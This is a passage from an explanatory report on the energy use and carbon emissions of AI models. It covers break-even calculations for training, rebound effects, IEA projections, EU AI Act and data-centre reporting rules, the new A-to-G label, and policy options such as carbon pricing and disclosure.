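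A personal computer has the same difficulty, because it usually serves one person. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) argues that running a model at home usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre. The measurements support this. The small Jetson computer described earlier used 0.56 J per token for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B is more than twice that size, but in a batch of 64 it would use about 0.09 J per token, a sixth as much, if the rest of the serving system adds as much as in Google's study.

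A local model can still use less energy per answer if it replaces a much larger one. At 0.56 J per token, a 300-token answer takes about 0.05 Wh, a fifth of Google's median. The small model handles far fewer questions well, so it suits simple jobs, such as correcting a sentence, on a device that is already on.

Keeping a separate machine running for the purpose is a poor choice. The idle workstation server described earlier would use as much electricity in a day as 8,000 median Gemini prompts. Emissions also depend on how clean the electricity is in each place, so a home on a very clean grid could emit less despite using more energy.

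### When does more training pay for itself?

Developers can also spend energy during training to save it during use. The number of queries needed to recover the investment is:

break-even queries = extra training energy ÷ energy saved per query

Suppose a developer uses another 65 MWh, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the running example a second time, and the resulting model uses 0.1 Wh less per query. The savings would offset the extra training energy after 650 million queries. ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day in December 2024. A service of that size would reach that total in under 16 hours, but a company with 10,000 queries a day would need 178 years.

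The break-even point for emissions also depends on where the training and the queries run. If the extra training ran in Sweden at 16 g/kWh and the queries ran on the average US grid at 429 g/kWh, the break-even point would fall to about 24 million queries.

This is why developers often train small models on far more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. Under the scaling law in the section on training runs, a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on enough additional text. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

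Suppose a 14-billion-parameter model would need 0.8 trillion tokens to match the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion. By the FLOP formula, training the smaller model would take 65 MWh, 13 MWh more than the larger one. In Ma and colleagues' tests at 64 requests, Qwen3-8B used 0.055 J less per token than Qwen3-14B, or about 0.095 J less with the rest of the serving system included. At the latter rate, the smaller model's savings would offset its extra training energy after about 500 billion tokens, or a billion answers of 500 tokens.

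Training a smaller model on more text can make up for only a limited difference in size. Each additional trillion tokens lowers the loss by less than the one before, while the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters stays the same. If that part alone keeps the smaller model's loss above the larger model's, no amount of extra text will let it match the larger model.

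## Do more efficient models lead to lower total emissions?

AI's total electricity use has risen even as AI has become far more efficient at each task. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built mainly for AI used 50% more. Efficiency gains may still have limited the increase, because AI use might have grown anyway and taken even more electricity without them.

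### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that worldwide emissions from training would level off and then fall before 2030 if all developers adopted their four practices. Their main evidence came from Google, where machine learning used 10% to 15% of the company's energy but accounted for 70% to 80% of its arithmetic, as measured during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They concluded that better models and chips had largely offset growing use, and suggested that limited budgets also encourage teams to avoid waste.

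Google's total energy use was growing, so a steady share for machine learning still meant a growing amount. The range is also wide enough that the share could have risen from 10% to 15%, a 50% increase on top of the growth in total use. In addition, the figures combine training with inference, while the forecast covered only training.

Patterson and colleagues also noted that data centres worldwide used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. That implies an efficiency gain of about 25% a year. Part of the gain came from companies moving work from underused server rooms to the cloud, which each company can do only once.

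Efficiency gains have not obviously slowed since then. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) cites Google's report that it gets over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as it did five years earlier, or about 43% more each year. Google's data centres still used 27% more electricity in 2024. If efficiency improved at its average rate that year, Google's computing grew by about 80%. One company's figures aren't directly comparable with a worldwide estimate, but they suggest that demand grew faster, not that efficiency gains stalled. In the United States, data centres' electricity use rose from 76 TWh in 2018 to more than 200 TWh in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026).

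The forecast has not been disproved, because it runs to 2030, it depends on every developer following the practices, and nobody publishes a worldwide total for training. But the evidence from individual models is against it.

### What happened to training emissions?

Morand and colleagues estimated the footprint of training 234 models released up to 2025, taken from a database of 897 notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. They used the reported chip-hours for 131 models and worked from the FLOP count for the other 103, using an average utilisation of 27%. They assumed that chips drew their full rated power and that each developer used its own country's average electricity mix.

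Energy use and emissions rose exponentially. Release date explained only about a third of the variation, because developers also kept releasing small models. Assuming 20% or 35% utilisation instead changed the average footprint by less than a fifth, and the trend remained.

The study estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 32.8 GWh and released about 15,000 tonnes, including 3,300 from making the hardware. Excluding hardware manufacturing, GPT-4's estimated emissions were about 22 times the 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

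Morand and colleagues found that the chips developers used became much more efficient, but training runs on the more efficient chips tended to use more energy. Developers were using more chips per run, and making each new chip also produced more emissions.

Their test of software is less convincing. They divided each model's training computation by its number of parameters, expected the result to fall as software improved, and found that it stayed level or rose. But by the FLOP formula, this ratio is six times the number of training tokens, so it rises whenever a developer trains on more text, even if the purpose is to make a small model good enough to replace a large one. A better measure is the computation needed to reach a fixed quality. According to research cited by the IEA, this has halved about every eight months for language models. Software therefore did improve a great deal, but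 developers mostly used the gain to build better models.

The researchers used national averages for the carbon intensity of electricity, which don't show whether a developer moved to a cleaner site. To test the effect of cleaner electricity, they ran a simulation that cut the carbon intensity of each model's electricity by 25% for every year after 2019. Training footprints still rose. A 25% yearly cut offsets growth in electricity use of only a third a year, and it doesn't reduce emissions from making chips. Such cuts also can't continue for long, because they would take carbon intensity from 400 g/kWh to 20 g/kWh, about the level of the cleanest grids today, in roughly ten years.

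The researchers conclude that the benefits of cleaner electricity are short-lived, but their simulation implies a large reduction in emissions. By 2025, the electricity would be 82% cleaner than without the cuts. For a model with the median embodied share of 23%, that would lower the total footprint by about 63%. This difference is easy to overlook on the study's graph because the graph uses a logarithmic scale.

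### Do notable models represent all training?

Epoch AI lists models that advanced the field or had a large influence, which favours big ones. Only a quarter of the listed models had enough information for Morand and colleagues to use. Their results therefore don't show that the typical training run has grown. A student fine-tuning a small model today may well use less energy than one did five years ago.

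The largest models matter most for the total. GPT-4's estimated emissions alone are a quarter of the 60,000 tonnes that Wang and colleagues estimated for 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face. So a trend among notable models is a reasonable guide to the direction of total training emissions, but not to their size. The study also leaves out development runs, which took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3.

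Final training runs may be growing more slowly than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An Anthropic employee clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter replied that "most" means the largest models could have used more.

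That limit is still high. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 320 times as much computation as training GPT-3. Under the assumptions of the worked example in the first section, it would use 77 GWh, 60 times as much as GPT-3, and release 31,000 tonnes at 400 g/kWh.

Smaller final training runs also don't imply lower total emissions, because the chips they free up can be used for experiments and customers' queries. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is not a direct measure of electricity use, but annualized spending rose about 90-fold, so the company's electricity use has almost certainly grown.

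### What is a rebound effect?

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads to more use, which cancels some or all of the saving. In a direct rebound, people use more of a service because it has become cheaper or faster. A shop that pays less for each chatbot answer might add the chatbot to every page of its website. In an indirect rebound, people spend the money they saved on something else that uses energy. The shop might leave its chatbot unchanged and start generating video advertisements. In a producer rebound, a developer uses better chips or software to build a larger model instead of using less energy to build the same one.

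*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives a formula for AI's effect on other industries. Applied to an AI service, it becomes:

change in energy = E × [(1 − η) × (1 + ε) − 1] + new uses

E is the initial energy use, η is the fraction saved per task, and ε is the growth in existing uses caused by the lower cost. Suppose a chat service uses 100 GWh a year. Its operator cuts the energy per answer by 90%, and people respond by asking for five times as many answers, so ε is 4. The service now uses 50 GWh a year. The expected saving was 90 GWh and the actual saving is 50 GWh, so the rebound is 44%.

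If the operator then adds a video feature that uses 70 GWh, total energy rises to 120 GWh, more than at the start. The video feature's energy use counts as rebound only if the savings from chat made the feature possible. If the company would have launched it anyway, it is ordinary growth. When rebound exceeds 100%, efficiency itself raises total use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

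### Does the growth in training show a rebound?

Morand and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a rebound. They count Google's steady 10% to 15% share as a sign of one because the company's total energy use was rising. But chips became more efficient in the same years that models became larger, so the two trends would be correlated even if neither had affected the other. To measure a rebound, researchers would need to know how large a model each developer would have trained on the older chips.

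Efficiency alone also can't explain why electricity use rose. A developer with a fixed electricity budget who switches to chips twice as efficient can do twice as much computation with the same amount of electricity. This is a complete rebound, but it doesn't raise consumption. For consumption to rise, someone has to spend more. Some of the extra money probably came from customers attracted by cheaper and better models, which would be a rebound. Some came from investors betting on future models, who might have paid for them anyway. The data on training don't show how much came from each.

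A shortage of chips is a stronger reason to expect a large rebound, at least for now. The IEA reports that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what it expects operators to install. If operators buy every available chip and keep it in use, halving the energy per answer only frees chips for other work, and total electricity use hardly changes until there are more chips than work for them.

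### Will efficiency eventually limit growth?

Gujral and colleagues argue that more efficient models won't lower total emissions without limits on total use. They draw on *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, in which Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply the Jevons paradox to AI. Luccioni and colleagues argue that technical efficiency can't guarantee lower emissions, because business incentives and social habits determine what companies do with the savings. A company that earns money when people use AI more will put a cheaper model into its search engine, its office software and its phones.

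Patterson and colleagues base their case for a plateau on the 2010s, when efficiency gains kept data centres' energy use almost flat. Energy use could level off again if people no longer had much use for more AI, or if investors stopped paying for new data centres. The disagreement is therefore mostly about demand. If halving the electricity used per answer less than doubles the number of answers, the service's total electricity use falls. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per Gemini prompt, which would lower total use unless the number of prompts rose at least 33-fold.

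Neither side has measured how demand for AI responds to cost. Gujral and colleagues show that companies report rising totals alongside efficiency gains, but not what the totals would have been without those gains. The precedent from the 2010s is weak too. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that adding computation now makes AI models perform better, so operators have a reason to use efficiency gains for more capable models. A company running an email server has no similar reason to give it ten times as much computation.

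### What the IEA expects by 2030

In its central projection, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 14% a year. AI-focused data centres would more than triple their use to about 465 TWh and account for at least two-thirds of the increase. A newer IEA projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects emissions to rise by 70% over the same period. If both projections start from 2025, each kilowatt-hour would release about a sixth less CO₂ by 2030, far too little to offset the growth in electricity use.

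These projections already include substantial efficiency gains, and the IEA's High Efficiency Case adds more. It assumes that demand for AI and other digital services is the same as in the central projection, but that developers choose models no larger than each task needs, keep making them more efficient, and may move some work onto phones and other local devices. Electricity use then falls below the central projection, but later than the IEA expected in 2025 because companies are investing heavily and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading.

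The High Efficiency Case holds demand fixed, so it excludes any rebound in use caused by lower costs, and its estimated saving is probably an upper limit. Moving work to phones also lowers the data-centre total without necessarily reducing total electricity use.

Making ordinary chat more efficient would have little effect on these totals. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year. That is under 1% of data centres' electricity use and less than three weeks of the growth in that use in 2025. Most of the planned capacity must be for something else, such as training, video or agents, but companies don't disclose how they will divide it.

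### What if efficiency had not improved?

By a rough calculation from the IEA's figures, if energy per task fell tenfold in a year while total electricity use rose by 50%, the number of comparable tasks grew 15-fold. The major AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the growth would have to come from heavier use per person and from training. The table sets electricity use at the start of the year to 100 and shows how the effect of efficiency depends on what would have happened without the efficiency gains.

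| Growth in work without the efficiency gain | Electricity without the gain | Electricity with it | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| 1.5-fold | 150 | 150 | None |
| 3-fold | 300 | 150 | 50% less |
| 15-fold | 1,500 | 150 | 90% less |

The last row is implausible, because no company could have found 15 times as much electricity or 15 times as many chips within a year, yet claims about the energy "saved" by efficiency usually assume it. The first row is just as unlikely, given how quickly investment was growing. If the supply of chips set the limit, operators would have installed about the same number with or without the efficiency gains, and the second row would be closest to the truth. In that case, efficiency gave people ten times as much AI and left emissions unchanged.

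This applies to the industry as a whole over a short period. A hospital that needs one fine-tuned model and chooses LoRA over full fine-tuning saves energy, as long as it doesn't use the time saved to train more models. On the single server that López-Rauhut and colleagues studied, filling the new card's spare capacity added far more emissions than the upgrade could save.

Switching to cleaner electricity is less likely than improving efficiency to encourage more computation. Halving the energy for a training run gives a developer a reason to train a larger model, because the same electricity budget now pays for twice as much training. Moving the run from an average grid to Sweden's gives no such reason unless power there is also cheaper.

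## How could policy encourage these practices?

Saving computation already saves money, so policy is needed mainly for practices that cut emissions without cutting costs. If a developer pays $2 an hour for each H100 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, training the 7-billion-parameter model in the running example costs about $118,000 in chip time and $5,200 in electricity. A software change that halves the chip-hours saves more than $60,000, which gives the developer a reason to make it even without a law.

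Power capping, by contrast, could cost the developer more than it saves. If the vision-transformer results from the section on electricity apply, capping each chip at 400 W would cut the run's energy use by 17% but make the run 18% longer. The developer would save about $900 on electricity and pay $21,000 more for chips. If the electricity emits 400 g of CO2e per kWh, the cap would avoid 4.4 tonnes, so the developer would break even only at a carbon price of about $4,600 a tonne.

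### Where cost and carbon part

| Practice | Why the market rewards it weakly |
|---|---|
| Choosing a clean grid | Moving the run from a 400 g/kWh grid to Sweden avoids 25 tonnes, but the bill changes only if power or chips cost less there |
| Keeping hardware for longer | The price of a new chip includes little or nothing for the emissions from making it |
| Reducing idle capacity | Turning customers away can cost a company more than running spare machines |
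| Sharing checkpoints and results | Other developers save the energy, while the one who shares may lose an advantage over them |
| Choosing a low-emission model | Customers rarely know what each model emits |

Competition doesn't solve the last problem, because few companies publish figures. Morand and colleagues found a training time for only 22% of the models in the Epoch AI database. *TokWatt*, a database of estimates for models in use, found per-query figures from three companies.

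As long as chips are scarce, operators already have a strong reason to keep them busy. Location and sharing are better targets for policy, because the potential savings are large and developers gain little from them.

### What the EU AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act is the main law in force that requires information on the energy use of individual models. It covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the energy requirement unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

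Each provider must keep technical documentation that includes:

- the number of parameters
- the computation used for training, the training time and other relevant details
- the model's "known or estimated energy consumption".

Providers give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The information that providers must give to companies building products on their models does not include energy use. A hospital choosing between two models therefore has no right under the Act to see how much energy either took to train.

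The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. On its documentation form, providers report training energy in megawatt-hours and the method used to estimate it. For inference, they report the amount of computation on a benchmark task but not the energy. Meta declined to sign the code but must still meet its obligations under the Act.

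The requirement has several gaps. A provider that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from computing resources. If two developers train the same model, one at 40% utilisation and the other at 20%, and both assume 40% when estimating energy from FLOP, both will report 65 MWh, even though the second will have used about twice as much. The documentation list also doesn't mention location, carbon intensity, embodied emissions or failed runs, so the AI Office can't calculate a carbon footprint from the required items alone.

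The duty does not apply to many developers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and the running example used slightly less, 8.4 × 10^22. Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which excludes almost all fine-tuning. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

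### What EU data centres report

Separate rules cover data centres. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report to a European database by 15 May each year. They report the previous year's total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water use, waste heat reuse and renewable energy use.

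At 1 kW per H100, the threshold is about 500 chips. A site just below it could train the running example in five days without reporting anything.

The public sees only national and EU totals from the database, and the Commission and member states must treat each site's figures as commercially confidential. The Energy Efficiency Directive, the law behind the database, separately requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except trade secrets. Even with confidential reporting, only about a third of operators had submitted complete data, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*.

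Many AI developers rent space or chips in someone else's data centre. The operator then files the report, which combines figures for all its customers, so readers can't tell whether a developer ran one efficient training job or repeated a failed one ten times.

### The new A-to-G label

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which will give each site a public label. Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, under which the database would produce the first labels by 15 August 2027.

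The label grades PUE and water use separately. The table lists the PUE limits from the March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) and the electricity the running example would need at each limit. The July draft left these limits unchanged.

| Class | Highest PUE | Electricity for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 68 MWh |
| B | 1.25 | 74 MWh |
| C | 1.35 | 80 MWh |
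| D | 1.5 | 89 MWh |
| E | 1.7 | 100 MWh |
| F | 1.9 | 112 MWh |
| G | No limit | Over 112 MWh |

Moving from the bottom of class E to the bottom of class A would save about a third of the electricity. But the grade predicts emissions poorly. A class A site with a PUE of 1.1 on a 400 g/kWh grid would release 26 tonnes for this run, while a class D site in Sweden would release 1.4 tonnes.

The label shows energy sources separately, and Linklaters describes two measures for them. The first counts renewable electricity certificates from any connected market area, without matching the hours of generation and use. The second is stricter and requires new power plants and matching in time. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) criticises how the scheme treats certificates. The first measure does let an operator improve its label by buying certificates from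 a dam that would have run anyway, so the second is more useful to buyers.

A site's PUE grade can also get worse when the site saves energy. Suppose its computing equipment draws 1,000 kW, and cooling and power conversion draw 150 kW. Its PUE is 1.15, which puts it in class A. The operator then switches off idle servers that draw 200 kW, and the cooling load falls by 10 kW. Total power drops by 18%, but PUE rises to 1.175 and the site falls to class B.

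Power usage effectiveness (PUE) counts all electricity that reaches a server as useful. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the spring draft more broadly for not addressing the efficiency of computing equipment. Linklaters reports that a review due by the end of 2028 may add indicators of this efficiency and audits of the data that operators submit.

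The July draft also moved the meter for computing equipment from the power distribution unit to the server rack. Under the PUE formula, this should make values slightly worse, because a meter closer to the servers leaves out losses in the cables and so records less energy for computing. Linklaters, however, expects the change to improve PUE values.

Technology companies object to the scheme for other reasons. Their trade association, CCIA, complains in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that a site in southern Spain faces the same thresholds as one in Finland, although cooling takes more energy in a hot climate. The Commission publishes a document that sets PUE against local weather, but the document doesn't change the grade. Whether uniform thresholds are a fault depends on the purpose of the label. A buyer who can choose any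 location should see all the energy that cooling takes in Spain, but a regulator judging whether a Spanish operator has designed its building well should compare it with others in Spain.

CCIA also points out that evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses water, so a better water grade can mean higher emissions. Publishing two separate grades at least makes this trade-off visible, whereas a single combined score, another option for the 2028 review, would hide it.

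### Rules in the United States, China and elsewhere

No US federal law appears to require developers to disclose a model's energy use or emissions. In January 2025, President Biden ordered that companies building AI data centres on federal land add enough new clean power generation to match the centres' electricity use. President Trump revoked the order that July.

California has a broader disclosure law, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023. It requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report emissions from their own operations and purchased electricity from 2026, and from their supply chains from 2027. These reports are public and need outside verification, but company-wide totals don't separate the emissions of AI models from those of offices or warehouses.

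China relies more on limits. A mandatory national standard from 2021 caps data centres' PUE at 1.5 and sets the top grade at 1.2 or below. Government purchasing rules issued in 2023 lower the maximum PUE to 1.3 starting in 2025 and raise the required share of renewable energy in steps to 100% in 2032. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, set a PUE limit of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026 and gave them two years to reach it.

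The table compares the main reporting rules.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the figures | Public? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | AI Office or national authorities, on request | No | The model's computation, training time and energy |
| EU data-centre database | Operators with 500 kW or more | Commission and member states | Only totals | The building |
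| EU data-centre label, expected from August 2027 | The same operators | Anyone | Yes, for each site | The building and its energy sources |
| California climate disclosure | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | The state and the public | Yes | The whole company |

Public figures cover a building or a whole company, and the figures that would show a developer's choices are private. China's and Germany's limits also apply only to the building.

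### Standards and labels for models

Standards bodies have tried to fill this gap with measures for software and models. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, wrote a formula called Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), which became the international standard ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, M is the software's share of embodied emissions, and R is a unit of work, such as one query. The formula uses the local grid's carbon intensity, and companies can't subtract certificates or offsets. Google's median Gemini prompt would therefore score about 0.09 g, roughly three times the market-based total Google reports.

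The foundation's version for AI applies the same formula to the stages of a model's life, with separate boundaries for those who build models and those who use them. The separation matters because a company that only sends queries to a model can't meter its training. The standard's weakness is that the user chooses R. A score per token, unlike a score per correct answer, favours a model that writes long answers. None of the three companies with published per-query figures presented its figure as an SCI score, which suggests limited use so far.

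ISO and its sister body, the IEC, also have a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. It describes the issues but sets no requirements.

The AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face, Salesforce and others launched in February 2025, resembles an appliance energy label. Testers run 1,000 queries for a standard task, such as summarising text, on an H100 GPU and record the GPU's energy use. Each model receives one to five stars relative to others tested on the same task. The score covers many open models, but it relies on companies to submit closed ones, and few of the most widely used commercial models have a rating. It excludes energy used by the rest of the server and the building, and it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

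The energy ranking of models can also change with the test conditions. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, Qwen3-Coder 30B used about half as much energy per token as Qwen3-8B with one request, but more than twice as much with 64. A label based on single requests would mislead the operator of a busy service. Separate ratings for light and heavy use would avoid this.

One advantage of relative stars over fixed limits is that they adjust as models become more efficient. The EU had to redraw its appliance scale in 2021 because, over decades, so many products had crowded into the classes from A+ to A+++. AI's energy use per task is falling so fast that a fixed scale for models would be out of date within months.

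### Would mandatory disclosure lower emissions?

The argument for disclosure is that customers, investors and rival developers can't respond to emissions they don't know about. *Reducing the carbon emissions of AI*, by researchers at Google and UC Berkeley, argues that publishing energy and carbon figures would make developers compete on more than quality. It also calls for data-centre companies to publish efficiency and clean-energy figures for each location, so customers could choose between sites. The IEA wants more systematic disclosure because better figures would improve forecasts of electricity demand.

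There is no evidence on how mandatory emissions disclosure affects AI developers, so the best guide is a similar rule in other industries. The United States began requiring large industrial sites to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 and published the results for each site. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after disclosure, partly because managers could compare their own site with others.

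That mechanism needs public figures for individual sites or models. The EU's national totals don't provide these, but the new labels might. An AI developer would also need to know how much energy others used for comparable work, which no current rule makes public.

Even a similar effect would be small compared with the industry's growth. If AI-focused data centres kept growing at their 2025 rate, rising electricity use would cancel a one-time cut of 7.9% in less than three months.

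Some researchers want much stricter requirements for developers. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends that developers complete a standard life-cycle assessment before releasing a model, and that independent checks replace self-reporting. It also recommends weighing a model's social benefits against its environmental harms before release. The report draws on a literature review and six interviews, which support its account of the risks but don't show that such rules would lower emissions.

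Independent checks of reported emissions are easier to justify than assessing before every release whether a model's social benefits outweigh its emissions. An auditor could catch implausible figures, such as the 5,380 tonnes on one Nvidia model card, by comparing chip-hours with FLOP. There is no agreed method for weighing social benefits against emissions, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

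A workable rule would start with the short reporting list proposed earlier and add a total for development runs. A rule that covered only the final run would miss most of the footprint of a project like Olmo 3, and could reward developers for moving computation from the final run to experiments.

### Public buyers and public computers

Governments can demand more of their suppliers than of the whole market. The European Commission (2026) wants its rating to help public bodies buy more sustainable digital services. Linklaters expects lenders to use it too, as well as assessments under the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

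Public buyers could compare the energy that models use to do the whole task at the accuracy it needs, rather than only the efficiency of the data centre. The choice of model can save more energy. Moving a service from a PUE of 1.3 to 1.1 saves 15% of its electricity, while replacing Gemma 4 31B with Qwen3-4B cut GPU energy per token by 90% in Ma and colleagues' tests. Comparing energy per task would also reward short answers, and suppliers could provide the figures in confidence if they insisted.

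Procurement rules affect only suppliers that want public contracts, and they take effect slowly when contracts last for years. Their main advantage is that one agency can test a method before a legislature imposes it on everyone.

Policy can act more directly on public supercomputers, because their operators already record what each job uses. They normally grant researchers a fixed number of chip-hours, which gives researchers no reason to save electricity. Under the H100 power cap described above, a researcher would complete 15% less work with the same hours. If the grant were a fixed number of kilowatt-hours, the same cap would allow about 20% more work.

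Switching to energy budgets would therefore make power capping benefit researchers rather than penalise them. Total electricity use wouldn't fall unless the operator also cut the grants, and slower jobs would lengthen the queue for chips. The method suits a centre with spare chips and limited power better than one with spare power and limited chips.

Grant conditions could also require researchers to report failed runs and publish checkpoints and logs. Repeating the experiments behind Drop-Upcycling would take about 220 MWh, so avoiding one repeat could save enough energy to justify a lot of storage. However, publishing this material saves energy only if someone would otherwise have done the same training.

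Public funding for shared base models makes sense where several groups already plan to train similar models, for example for the same language. Funding a model that nobody had planned to train adds emissions, even if thousands of people later fine-tune it. A funder could ask each applicant which existing checkpoint it had tried and why that wasn't good enough.

### Conference rules

Morand and colleagues want researchers in language processing to assess a model's environmental impact alongside its test scores. Conferences already have a way to collect the data. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors for the type of hardware and the running time of each experiment. It also asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, took more computation than the experiments reported, a disclosure that no law above requires.

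The checklist encourages reporting but does not guarantee it, because authors may answer "no" if they explain why. Organisers could require the GPU-hour total, which would add almost no work for authors who keep logs. They should not rank papers by it, because a low total can result from careful planning or from reusing a model that took a lot of compute to train and leaving that compute out.

Conferences also have little influence over companies that release models without submitting papers. Conference rules are most useful for university research, where researchers are more likely to repeat one another's experiments.

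### Carbon pricing and clean-power conditions

A carbon price applies to emissions wherever they occur, so regulators don't have to decide which practice is best. At $100 per tonne, it would add about $2,600 to the running example on a 400 g/kWh grid, or roughly 2% of the $123,000 bill. That could be enough to change a developer's choice between two sites with similar costs, but not to make the developer cap power, delay a product or give up a larger model.

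A carbon price would be small compared with the industry's spending. At $100 per tonne, data centres' estimated electricity emissions for 2024 would cost about $18 billion. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025.

Carbon pricing may work better on power companies than on developers. In the EU, power stations must buy allowances from a limited supply, so extra demand from data centres raises the price of allowances and encourages cuts elsewhere. As long as the limit holds, an AI developer that saves electricity mostly frees allowances for others. Its savings make the limit cheaper to meet, but total emissions fall by less than the emissions it avoids.

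Clean-power conditions affect new demand more directly. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres must meet at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the country, with several years to comply. Because the electricity must be additional, data centres can't meet the condition with certificates from old dams, but yearly matching still lets them count renewable electricity generated at different hours from when they use power.

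The IEA proposes that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that can reduce their demand on the grid when electricity is scarce. Training models is better suited to this than serving them to users. But the offer cuts emissions only if the data centre responds by using less power or drawing on clean storage. If it starts a gas turbine instead, demand on the grid falls but emissions may rise.

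### Efficiency standards

Minimum standards remove the worst-performing data centres from the market, including those whose operators ignore labels. The EU is consulting on standards for data centres until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study started in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal is due well before the study ends.

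A limit on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to the electricity used by its computing equipment, works best for inefficient server rooms. Lowering PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 saves 20% of the electricity for the same computing load. Such a limit does little at the large cloud sites that train most big models, because many already have a PUE near 1.1.

Energy standards would be much harder to write for AI models than for refrigerators. A refrigerator does the same job for years, so a regulator can limit the electricity it uses for a given volume. People use language models for tasks from correcting a sentence to writing software, so no single limit would suit them all. A rule requiring services to turn off long reasoning by default for simple questions would be easier to apply, though someone would still have to define a simple question.

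### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies argue, with some merit, that energy figures reveal commercial secrets. Anyone who knows a training run's energy use and chip type can estimate how much computation it used to within roughly a factor of two. If they also know the parameter count, they can estimate how much text the developer used. Even figures for whole data centres have caused disputes about confidentiality, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026).

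The objection to disclosure is weaker for older models and for some kinds of data. Meta has published chip-hours for its Llama models and still competes. A regulator could receive exact figures immediately and publish them after a year, when newer models have replaced most of the ones they describe. The carbon intensity of a site's electricity and the share of computation spent on failed runs reveal much less about how a model works.

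A company can make its footprint look smaller by reporting its median prompt instead of the mean, or by counting only its most efficient data centres, as in the narrower of Google's two Gemini calculations. Rules should therefore fix what a figure includes, require the total as well as the average, and let auditors see the underlying logs. Companies could still game such rules, but false claims would be easier to detect.

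### Relocation and small developers

CCIA warns that the EU's rating could push data-centre investment abroad. A label alone gives companies little reason to move, but stricter rules might give them a strong one, since training is easy to relocate. Emissions would fall if a training run moved from Germany to Norway, but rise if it moved to a grid that burns mostly coal.

US experience shows that companies respond to what a reporting rule does and doesn't cover. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants covered by the federal reporting programme cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned plants outside the programme shifted some emissions to those plants.

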